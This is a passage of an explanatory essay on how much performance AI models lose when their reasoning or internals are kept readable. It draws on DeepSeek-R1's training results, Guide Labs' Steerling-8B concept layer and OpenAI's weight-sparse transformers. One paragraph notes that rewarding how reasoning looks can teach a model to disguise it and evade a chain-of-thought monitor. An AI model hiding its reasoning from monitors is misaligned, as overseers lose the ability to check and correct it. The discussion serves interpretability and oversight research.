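These comparisons involve models of at most 8 billion parameters. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), by the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes training a far larger model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, which has 671 billion parameters and uses 37 billion for each token. All the reasoning was in text, so the work provides no direct evidence about hidden vectors, but it is relevant to how much it matters whether that text follows human habits.

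DeepSeek first trained a model called R1-Zero by reinforcement learning. The reward depended on whether the answer was correct and whether the reasoning sat between the right markers, but not on the content of the reasoning. DeepSeek's researchers skipped the usual stage of imitating worked solutions because they suspected that human reasoning patterns limit what a model explores. They argue that solutions written by people often leave out the checking and backtracking that a learner needs. During training, the model's accuracy on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and its chains of thought grew much longer.

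R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. DeepSeek made two changes to fix this in the released model, R1, and they help to show how much performance is lost by making the reasoning readable.

One was a reward for using a single language, equal to the share of words in the chain of thought that are in the target language. A chain with 900 English words out of 1,000 would earn 0.9 if the target were English. In a separate test of this reward, DeepSeek found that it slightly reduced performance, but kept it because people prefer readable reasoning. The reward applies only mild pressure, since translating the last 100 words would add 0.1, while a correct answer to a mathematics problem earns 1.

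The other change was to start from a few thousand examples of readable reasoning. R1-Zero generated the solutions, annotators rewrote some of them in a natural, conversational style, and a language model rewrote more of them using those as a pattern. People then checked the results. The examples were therefore in a human style, but the model had largely found the reasoning itself.

DeepSeek tested the model at each stage. In the table, the second column shows the base model after training on the readable examples. The third shows it after reinforcement learning with the language reward, and the last shows the finished R1, after further training on a much broader range of data.

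| Test | R1-Zero | Readable examples only | Then reinforcement learning | Finished R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 79.8 |
| CNMO 2024 (mathematics) | 88.1 | 58.0 | 73.9 | 78.8 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 75.8 | 66.1 | 70.7 | 71.5 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 50.0 | 57.5 | 63.5 | 65.9 |
| MMLU-Pro (general knowledge) | 68.9 | 74.1 | 83.8 | 84.0 |
| IF-Eval (following instructions) | 46.6 | 71.7 | 72.0 | 83.3 |

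The readable examples made the model much better at following instructions and helped with programming. But its scores in mathematics and science were well below R1-Zero's, which DeepSeek attributes to the small number of examples. Reinforcement learning then made up much of the difference.

Comparing R1-Zero with the model in the third column is most useful for judging the exploration hypothesis, because both had been trained with reinforcement learning on reasoning problems. R1-Zero scored 4 to 14 points higher on the three mathematics and science tests, but 13 to 25 points lower on the other three. Even the finished R1 scored lower than R1-Zero on CNMO and GPQA.

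This gives the hypothesis some support in mathematics and science, but the two models differ in too many ways for the comparison to be conclusive. The third-column model had both the readable examples and the language reward, so the table doesn't show their separate effects. The competitions also contain few problems. AIME has 30 a year, so a four-point difference is about one problem.

R1-Zero also learned from human patterns. Its base model was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens of web pages and books, including much mathematics and code, and some of those pages contained answers written by OpenAI's models. *DeepSeek-R1* says this material enabled the model to produce plausible solutions for reinforcement learning to select from. Without it, random attempts at a competition problem would almost never earn a reward. A better reading of the experiment is that human text made the search for solutions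 possible, and that training the model to imitate a particular style of worked solution may then have narrowed that search.

### What it costs to keep reasoning readable

DeepSeek's language reward measures only one aspect of readability. A chain of thought can be entirely in English and still leave out the step that decided the answer. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes legibility, which is whether a person can follow the reasoning, from coverage, which is whether the reasoning contains everything a person would need to reach the same output. Another language model scores each chain of thought on both.

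Several frontier models of the time scored highly on difficult tests. Emmons and colleagues present these scores as a measure of how readable reasoning is by default, and say they can't replace tests against a model that is trying to evade its monitor. Training that rewards a model for how its reasoning looks can also teach it to disguise that reasoning.

A model with high scores might reach the same accuracy with less computation if nobody needed to follow its reasoning. Measuring the difference would require training at least two models in the same way, except for how much of their reasoning they must write out, and then counting how much extra computation the more readable one needs to match the other. DeepSeek's test of its language reward comes close to this for legibility, but requiring a model to write out all its reasoning would constrain it much more. This would rule out skipped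 steps as well as mixed languages, and so limit the model's ability to carry unwritten results to its answer.

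## What the constraint costs as models grow

Even a careful measurement of that extra computation would apply only to models of the size tested. Kaplan thought that enforced readability might hinder extremely capable systems much less than the models of his day. It might instead hinder them more, because a stronger model may rely on more ideas that people have no names for. The companies Guide Labs and OpenAI have each trained more readable language models at several sizes. Guide Labs adds a layer of named concepts, and OpenAI removes most of the connections between neurons.

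### Equal compute and equal loss

Researchers study such questions with scaling laws, which are curves that relate a model's loss to the compute spent on training it. A common form is

L(C) = L∞ + A·C^(−b)

Here *C* is the number of arithmetic operations in training, L∞ is a floor on the loss set by how unpredictable the text is, and *A* and *b* come from fitting the curve to real models. To compare two designs at equal compute, researchers choose a budget. For each design, they train models of several sizes, each on the full budget (larger ones see less text), and record the lowest loss. Repeating this at several budgets gives one curve per design.

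A language model's loss is usually measured in nats. A loss of 2.72 nats means the model typically gives the correct token a probability of about 6.6%. Adding 0.11 nats to the loss lowers that probability to about 5.9%.

People who call the penalty for readability fixed may mean a constant gap in loss or a constant multiple of compute, which are very different. With a constant gap, for example, a readable model might always be 0.05 nats worse than an ordinary model at the same compute, even as the ordinary model's loss above the floor halves with every hundredfold increase in compute.

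| Compute of the ordinary model | Its loss above the floor | Compute the readable model needs to match it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 unit | 1.00 nats | 1.4 times as much |
| 100 units | 0.50 nats | 2.0 times as much |
| 10,000 units | 0.25 nats | 4.4 times as much |
| 1,000,000 units | 0.125 nats | 30 times as much |

Once the ordinary model's loss is within 0.05 nats of the floor, the readable model can never match it, as with the 3.1% error in the pump example. If the readable model only required a constant multiple of the compute, the problem would be much smaller, because the gap in loss would shrink as both models approached the floor.

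### A layer of 33,732 named concepts

Guide Labs' *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) claims that readable structure imposes a small penalty that stays fixed as models grow. Guide Labs sells models of this kind, so it has a commercial interest in the result, but it published enough detail for others to check the claim. Its main model, Steerling-8B, has 8 billion parameters.

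The concepts are mostly topics, such as Mediterranean cuisine or gradient descent. A language model tagged a sample of text passages, Guide Labs merged the tags into a fixed list, and a smaller network then labelled 11 billion passages with concepts from that list. In a blind test on 34 concepts, people rated how well names fitted the words typical of each concept, giving machine-written names an average of 3.98 out of 5 and names written by other people 3.50.

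The labelling took between 2% and 3% as much compute as training Steerling-8B. Running a network of 0.6 billion parameters over 1.5 trillion tokens takes about 2 × 10²¹ operations, assuming the usual two operations per parameter per token.

For each token, the transformer's last layer produces a hidden vector *h*. One small network turns *h* into an activation between 0 and 1 for each of the 33,732 named concepts. Another does the same for 101,196 unlabelled concepts, whose meaning the model is free to choose. Every concept also has its own learned vector. The module multiplies each vector by its activation and adds up the results, which gives a sum k̂ for the named concepts and a sum û for the unlabelled ones. Whatever these sums miss goes into a residual, ε = h − k̂ − û. The vector that goes on to the output layer is

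h̄ = k̂ + û + ε

The output layer is linear, so each token's score is exactly the sum of a contribution from each concept and one from the residual.

Four losses train the model together:

L = L_text + λ_c·L_concept + λ_r·L_reconstruction + λ_i·L_independence

The text loss measures how well the model predicts tokens. The concept loss compares the activations with the labels, which indicate only that a concept appears somewhere in a passage. The module therefore computes the probability that at least one token expresses the concept, 1 − (1 − k₁)(1 − k₂)…, where k₁, k₂, … are the concept's activations at each token. If the activations are 0.5 and 0.2 at two tokens and 0 elsewhere, the probability is 0.6.

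The reconstruction loss trains the unlabelled concepts to match what is left of *h* after the vectors of the correct named concepts are subtracted. The independence loss penalises correlation between k̂ and û so the unlabelled concepts don't duplicate the named ones. For part of training, the module uses the correct concepts instead of its own predictions, a form of teacher forcing meant to limit leakage.

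### How little the module holds back

The module sits after the transformer's last layer, so Steerling-8B's 32 layers can do all their computation in ordinary hidden vectors. The model uses the concepts only to turn the result into a choice of token. Putting the module halfway through the network would force the later layers to compute with the concepts, which is probably much harder. Guide Labs acknowledges that its definition of interpretability does not make the whole model understandable.

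Even at the last step, the concepts don't restrict what gets through. Substituting the definition of the residual gives

h̄ = k̂ + û + (h − k̂ − û) = h

The output layer receives the same vector with or without the module, so deleting the module from the finished model would not change any answer. In normal use, the module is therefore closer to a side explanation than to an explanation bottleneck.

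Training puts some pressure on the model to use the concepts by randomly dropping part of the residual, at a rate of 30% in the comparison runs. The amount of pressure is unclear because Guide Labs gives two incompatible descriptions of another setting, α_unknown, which it sets to 1 in the last phase of those runs. By the main definition, setting it to 1 replaces û with whatever remains of *h* after subtracting the correct named concepts, which would let almost everything through. According to an appendix, however, the model relies entirely on its learned unlabelled concepts in that phase.

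Guide Labs measures how much of each prediction flows through the concepts by comparing the size of their contribution to the token scores with that of the residual. For Steerling-8B, the concepts' share is 87.6%. But that figure includes both named and unlabelled concepts, and there are three times as many unlabelled ones, so most of the flow could be through them.

Concept vectors can also drift from their named meanings without affecting performance. In a test on a smaller model, Guide Labs gradually stopped supplying the correct concepts during training. The model predicted text as well as before, but its concept vectors matched their names less well. A language model judge rated the match at about 2.6 out of 5, compared with 3.7 when the correct concepts were still used half the time. This resembles the leakage in smaller concept models, which could answer well even when their units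 didn't keep their labelled meanings.

A forum post titled *Steerling-8B* raises a related worry that training activations to match labels could make a model look interpretable without the concepts having any causal effect on its decisions. Guide Labs' steering tests partly address this by showing that concept vectors can influence what the model writes. Adding a concept's vector to the hidden states put more of that concept into the text than asking for it in the prompt did, although the writing got worse. But roughly a third of the less common concepts never became active in the first version of Steerling-8B, no matter how strongly Guide Labs pushed them.

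Removing the residual brings the design much closer to a real bottleneck. Guide Labs tried this on a model with 1.5 billion parameters, not counting embeddings, trained on about 30 billion tokens. The loss was worse than with the residual throughout training. On HellaSwag, where a model must pick the most plausible of four continuations, accuracy levelled off at about 31%, compared with 36% with the residual. Guessing would give 25%, so removing the residual eliminated almost half of the model's improvement over guessing.

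That version still had its unlabelled concepts, and a layer of named concepts alone would presumably do worse. But some of the penalty may come from compression, because Guide Labs had restricted the unlabelled vectors to 256 of the 2,304 dimensions of *h* to save memory. Guide Labs kept the residual partly because it did not know how the penalty would compound in larger models, so the effect of scale on the version most like a bottleneck is unknown.

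### The paired runs

The evidence for a fixed penalty comes from models that kept the residual. Guide Labs trained two kinds of language model, each with and without the concept module. One kind predicts the next token. The other, a diffusion model like Steerling-8B, fills in masked tokens in blocks of 64. Guide Labs trained each of the four families at four compute budgets, with four to six model sizes per budget, using the same data and optimiser throughout. The budgets include the module's own operations, so the models with the module got no extra compute.

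According to Guide Labs, the curves with and without the module are parallel, with a small constant gap between them. The exponents it fitted do not match this description. In the table, a more negative exponent means loss falls faster as compute increases. The estimated floor comes from a separate fit.

| Model family | Exponent of loss | Estimated floor (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Next-token, no concepts | −0.060 | 1.857 |
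| Next-token, with concepts | −0.070 | 1.193 |
| Diffusion, no concepts | −0.053 | 2.658 |
| Diffusion, with concepts | −0.072 | 1.942 |

Within each pair, the 90% intervals for the exponents don't overlap. If these trends are right, the gap is shrinking, and with enough compute the readable models would overtake the others. Each tenfold increase in compute would improve the readable model's loss relative to its partner's by about 2% for next-token models and 4% for diffusion models, or about 0.07 and 0.13 nats at a loss of 3 nats.

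Guide Labs does not believe this either. It says the list of concepts stays the same size while the rest of the model grows, so the module hinders the smallest models most. The module makes up about 89% of the parameters in the smallest configuration, whose backbone has 10 million parameters, and about 4% in Steerling-8B. By the company's formula, it takes about two-thirds of the operations in that smallest configuration and 9% in one with a 1.5-billion-parameter backbone. The small readable models therefore do unusually badly, which makes the improvement at larger sizes look steep.

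This explanation is sensible, but it undercuts the claim of a fixed penalty, because the measured gap then combines the loss from including a large module with any loss from readability itself. For example, if the loss from the module fell from 0.20 to 0.05 nats between two budgets while the loss from readability rose from 0.01 to 0.05, the total gap would fall from 0.21 to 0.10 nats, even though the part that will matter in large models had grown fivefold. A control model with the same extra parameters but no concept labels would help separate the two.

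The estimated floors have the same problem. Both models in a pair predict the same text, and the module with its residual passes on the same vector, so their true floors should be equal, but the fits put the readable models' floors about 0.7 nats lower. Guide Labs says this kind of fit absorbs the smallest models' poor results into the floor, so the lower floors are not evidence that concepts help large models.

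The comparison also covers a narrower range of compute than the three orders of magnitude Guide Labs describes. The budgets it lists run from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 3.09 × 10²⁰ operations, a factor of about 50, and the models with and without concepts overlap only from about 10¹⁹ to 10²⁰. A gap that widened quickly over that range would probably have shown up, but a slow increase would be hard to detect while the module's overhead was shrinking.

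### Steerling-8B against its peers

Steerling-8B took 7.6 × 10²² operations to train, 760 times as many as the largest training run without the module. It has no counterpart trained without the module, so the module's effect at this size has to be inferred from other comparisons.

Guide Labs fitted a curve to its small diffusion models with concepts and predicted that Steerling-8B would reach a loss of 2.61 nats. The actual loss was 2.72. The difference of 0.11 nats, which Guide Labs highlights, is a forecasting error. It shows that the company can predict the performance of its own design fairly well, but it doesn't measure how much the concept module raises the loss. The error could be just as small if the module raised the loss a lot.

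Guide Labs also compared Steerling-8B with six open models of similar size, each trained with 2 to 16 times as much compute. Steerling-8B scored within about 10% of them on average. The table gives the average over the company's seven tests, then the average without GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems.

| Model | Compute relative to Steerling-8B | All seven tests | Without GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
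| Steerling-8B | 1 | 51.6 | 52.9 |
| LLaMA2 7B | about 2 | 48.2 | 54.0 |
| DeepSeek 7B | about 2 | 49.3 | 54.6 |
| LLaDA 8B | about 2 | 61.8 | 60.4 |
| OLMo 2 7B | about 4 | 67.3 | 67.3 |
| Gemma 1 7B | about 5 | 60.4 | 62.8 |
| LLaMA3 8B | about 16 | 60.0 | 61.9 |

The claim is accurate as an average, but the individual gaps range from a lead of 3 points to a deficit of nearly 16. Steerling-8B's lead over LLaMA2 and DeepSeek depends entirely on GSM8K. Steerling-8B scored 14.0% on that test after its main training run and 44.4% after a further 150 billion tokens that included a lot of mathematics. LLaDA, the other diffusion model, is 10 points ahead of Steerling-8B but used about twice the compute.

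These comparisons don't isolate the effect of the concept module, because the models also differ in their data and training methods. Some of the shortfall probably has nothing to do with concepts. Guide Labs found that its schedule for masking tokens became too aggressive halfway through training, and the score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, then fell by about a quarter from its peak. The further training, with a gentler schedule, raised it from 29.8% to 46.4%. Steerling-8B shows that a useful model of this size can include such a module, but nobody knows how much better the same run would have gone without one.

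### Why readable neurons need more room

There is a general reason to expect a readable network to perform worse than an ordinary one of the same size. Neurons in ordinary networks often respond to several unrelated things. One proposed explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature a direction spread across many neurons. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) describes this as the idea that a dense network approximates a much larger, untangled network with few connections.

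A layer of 1,000 neurons has room for only 1,000 directions at right angles to one another. But it has room for a great many that are nearly at right angles, and these interfere only slightly. If the directions are random and *s* other features are active at equal strength, reading off one feature picks up noise of about

noise / signal ≈ √(s / number of neurons)

With 10 other features active, the noise is 10% of the signal. With 100 it is 32%, and with 1,000 it is as large as the signal. The noise doesn't depend on the total number of features, so a layer of 1,000 neurons can store 10,000 features as long as only about ten are active at a time. This sparsity is realistic for features like "Mediterranean cuisine" or "inside a nested list".

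If every neuron has to represent a single feature, the same layer can hold only 1,000 features. The network must either drop nine out of ten features or become ten times as wide. Dropping features increases approximation error, while extra width requires more compute and memory.

Guide Labs chose to make its readable layer wide. The layer has 134,928 activations, about 33 for each of the 4,096 numbers in the hidden vector, so the concepts don't have to share neurons. This is feasible for one layer at the end of the network, but doing the same throughout would take far more computation.

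Superposition doesn't determine how much extra width a readable network needs as models grow. If the number of useful features grows in proportion to the number of neurons, a readable network must be wider by a constant factor. That factor rises if the number of features grows faster than the number of neurons, and falls if larger networks run out of useful features to add.

### Removing connections instead

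Gao and colleagues at OpenAI tried to discourage superposition throughout a network by limiting its connections. They trained transformers on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. They gradually tightened the limit until about one weight in a thousand remained in the sparsest models. This left each neuron with only a few connections, which makes it hard to spread a concept over many neurons.

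The lay summary of *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, published for the ICML conference in 2026, describes a design with many more neurons and far fewer connections per neuron. This design is not an explanation bottleneck, because it doesn't force information through named concepts or text, and people still have to work out what each neuron does.

To measure readability, the researchers wrote 20 simple tasks with two possible answers, such as whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they looked for the smallest part of the network, or circuit, that could still do it. They froze everything else at its average activation, so it could no longer respond to the input. When a sparse model and a dense model had the same loss on ordinary code, the sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller. Deleting only the circuit badly damaged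 performance on the task.

The circuit for quotation marks has nine connections. In an early layer, one neuron detects an opening quotation mark and another distinguishes single from double. A later layer uses the first neuron's output to find the mark and copies the second neuron's output to the end of the string, where it determines the answer.

Another circuit counts nested brackets by averaging a bracket signal over all the preceding text. Gao and colleagues realised that a very long list should dilute the average and cause a wrong answer. It did, and long lists also caused wrong answers in dense models of similar ability. This is stronger evidence that the researchers understood the circuit than its small size alone, because they used their explanation to predict a failure that nobody had seen.

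For a fixed total number of parameters, making a model sparser shrank its circuits but raised its loss, as the superposition argument predicts. Larger models improved this tradeoff. Enlarging a model while keeping the same number of nonzero weights reduced both its loss and the size of its circuits.

Part of the reason is that a weight's position carries information, as well as its value. Recording which weights are kept takes about 4.7 bits per kept weight if one in ten is kept, and about 11.4 bits if one in a thousand is kept. A larger, sparser network can therefore express more with the same number of connections, and there are fewer connections to untangle at each neuron.

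This result gives some support to Kaplan's conjecture, but it comes from comparing sparse models with one another and doesn't account for the compute needed to train them. Gao and colleagues estimate that a sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much compute, for both training and use, as a dense model of comparable ability. The factor may be so large because hardware built for dense matrices still multiplies all the zeros in a sparse one. For example, a matrix connecting 1,000 neurons to 1,000 others has a million entries. Making both sides ten times as wide raises that to 100 million. If only one entry in a hundred is nonzero, the wider matrix still has a million nonzero weights, but the hardware does a hundred times as much work.

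Some of the waste might be avoidable. Many neurons in the sparse models stop contributing, and software that skips the zeros would help. But Gao and colleagues think networks with irregular patterns of zeros are unlikely to approach the efficiency of dense ones, and they rule out training a frontier model this way. Their estimate is also too broad for us to tell whether the multiple rises or falls as models grow.

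Gao and colleagues struggled to keep models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero parameters. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, still lists this as a problem. Within that range, weight sparsity seems to make models easier to interpret. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights can be explained one at a time, far more than in dense models.

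The method already works less well on harder tasks. The main parts of the bracket-counting circuit have 283 connections to the rest of the network, compared with 41 for the quotation-mark circuit, and parts left out of the simplified account have another 1,217. In complex circuits, some concepts are still spread across several neurons that also do other jobs. Gao and colleagues suggest that a little of this superposition may be fundamentally useful to a network, or that their models may be too narrow. They also say that more capable models might do complex tasks in ways that have no simple description. If so, requiring models to be simple to describe would hinder them more as they became more capable.

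Their alternative is to leave the dense model unchanged and train a sparse, more readable model beside it, with "bridges" that translate activations between the two at every layer. In an early test, the researchers changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and passed the change across a bridge. The dense model then became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark. To save compute, they propose training bridged sparse models only for narrow but important behaviour, such as deception. The dense model would stay efficient because its answers would not pass through the sparse one.
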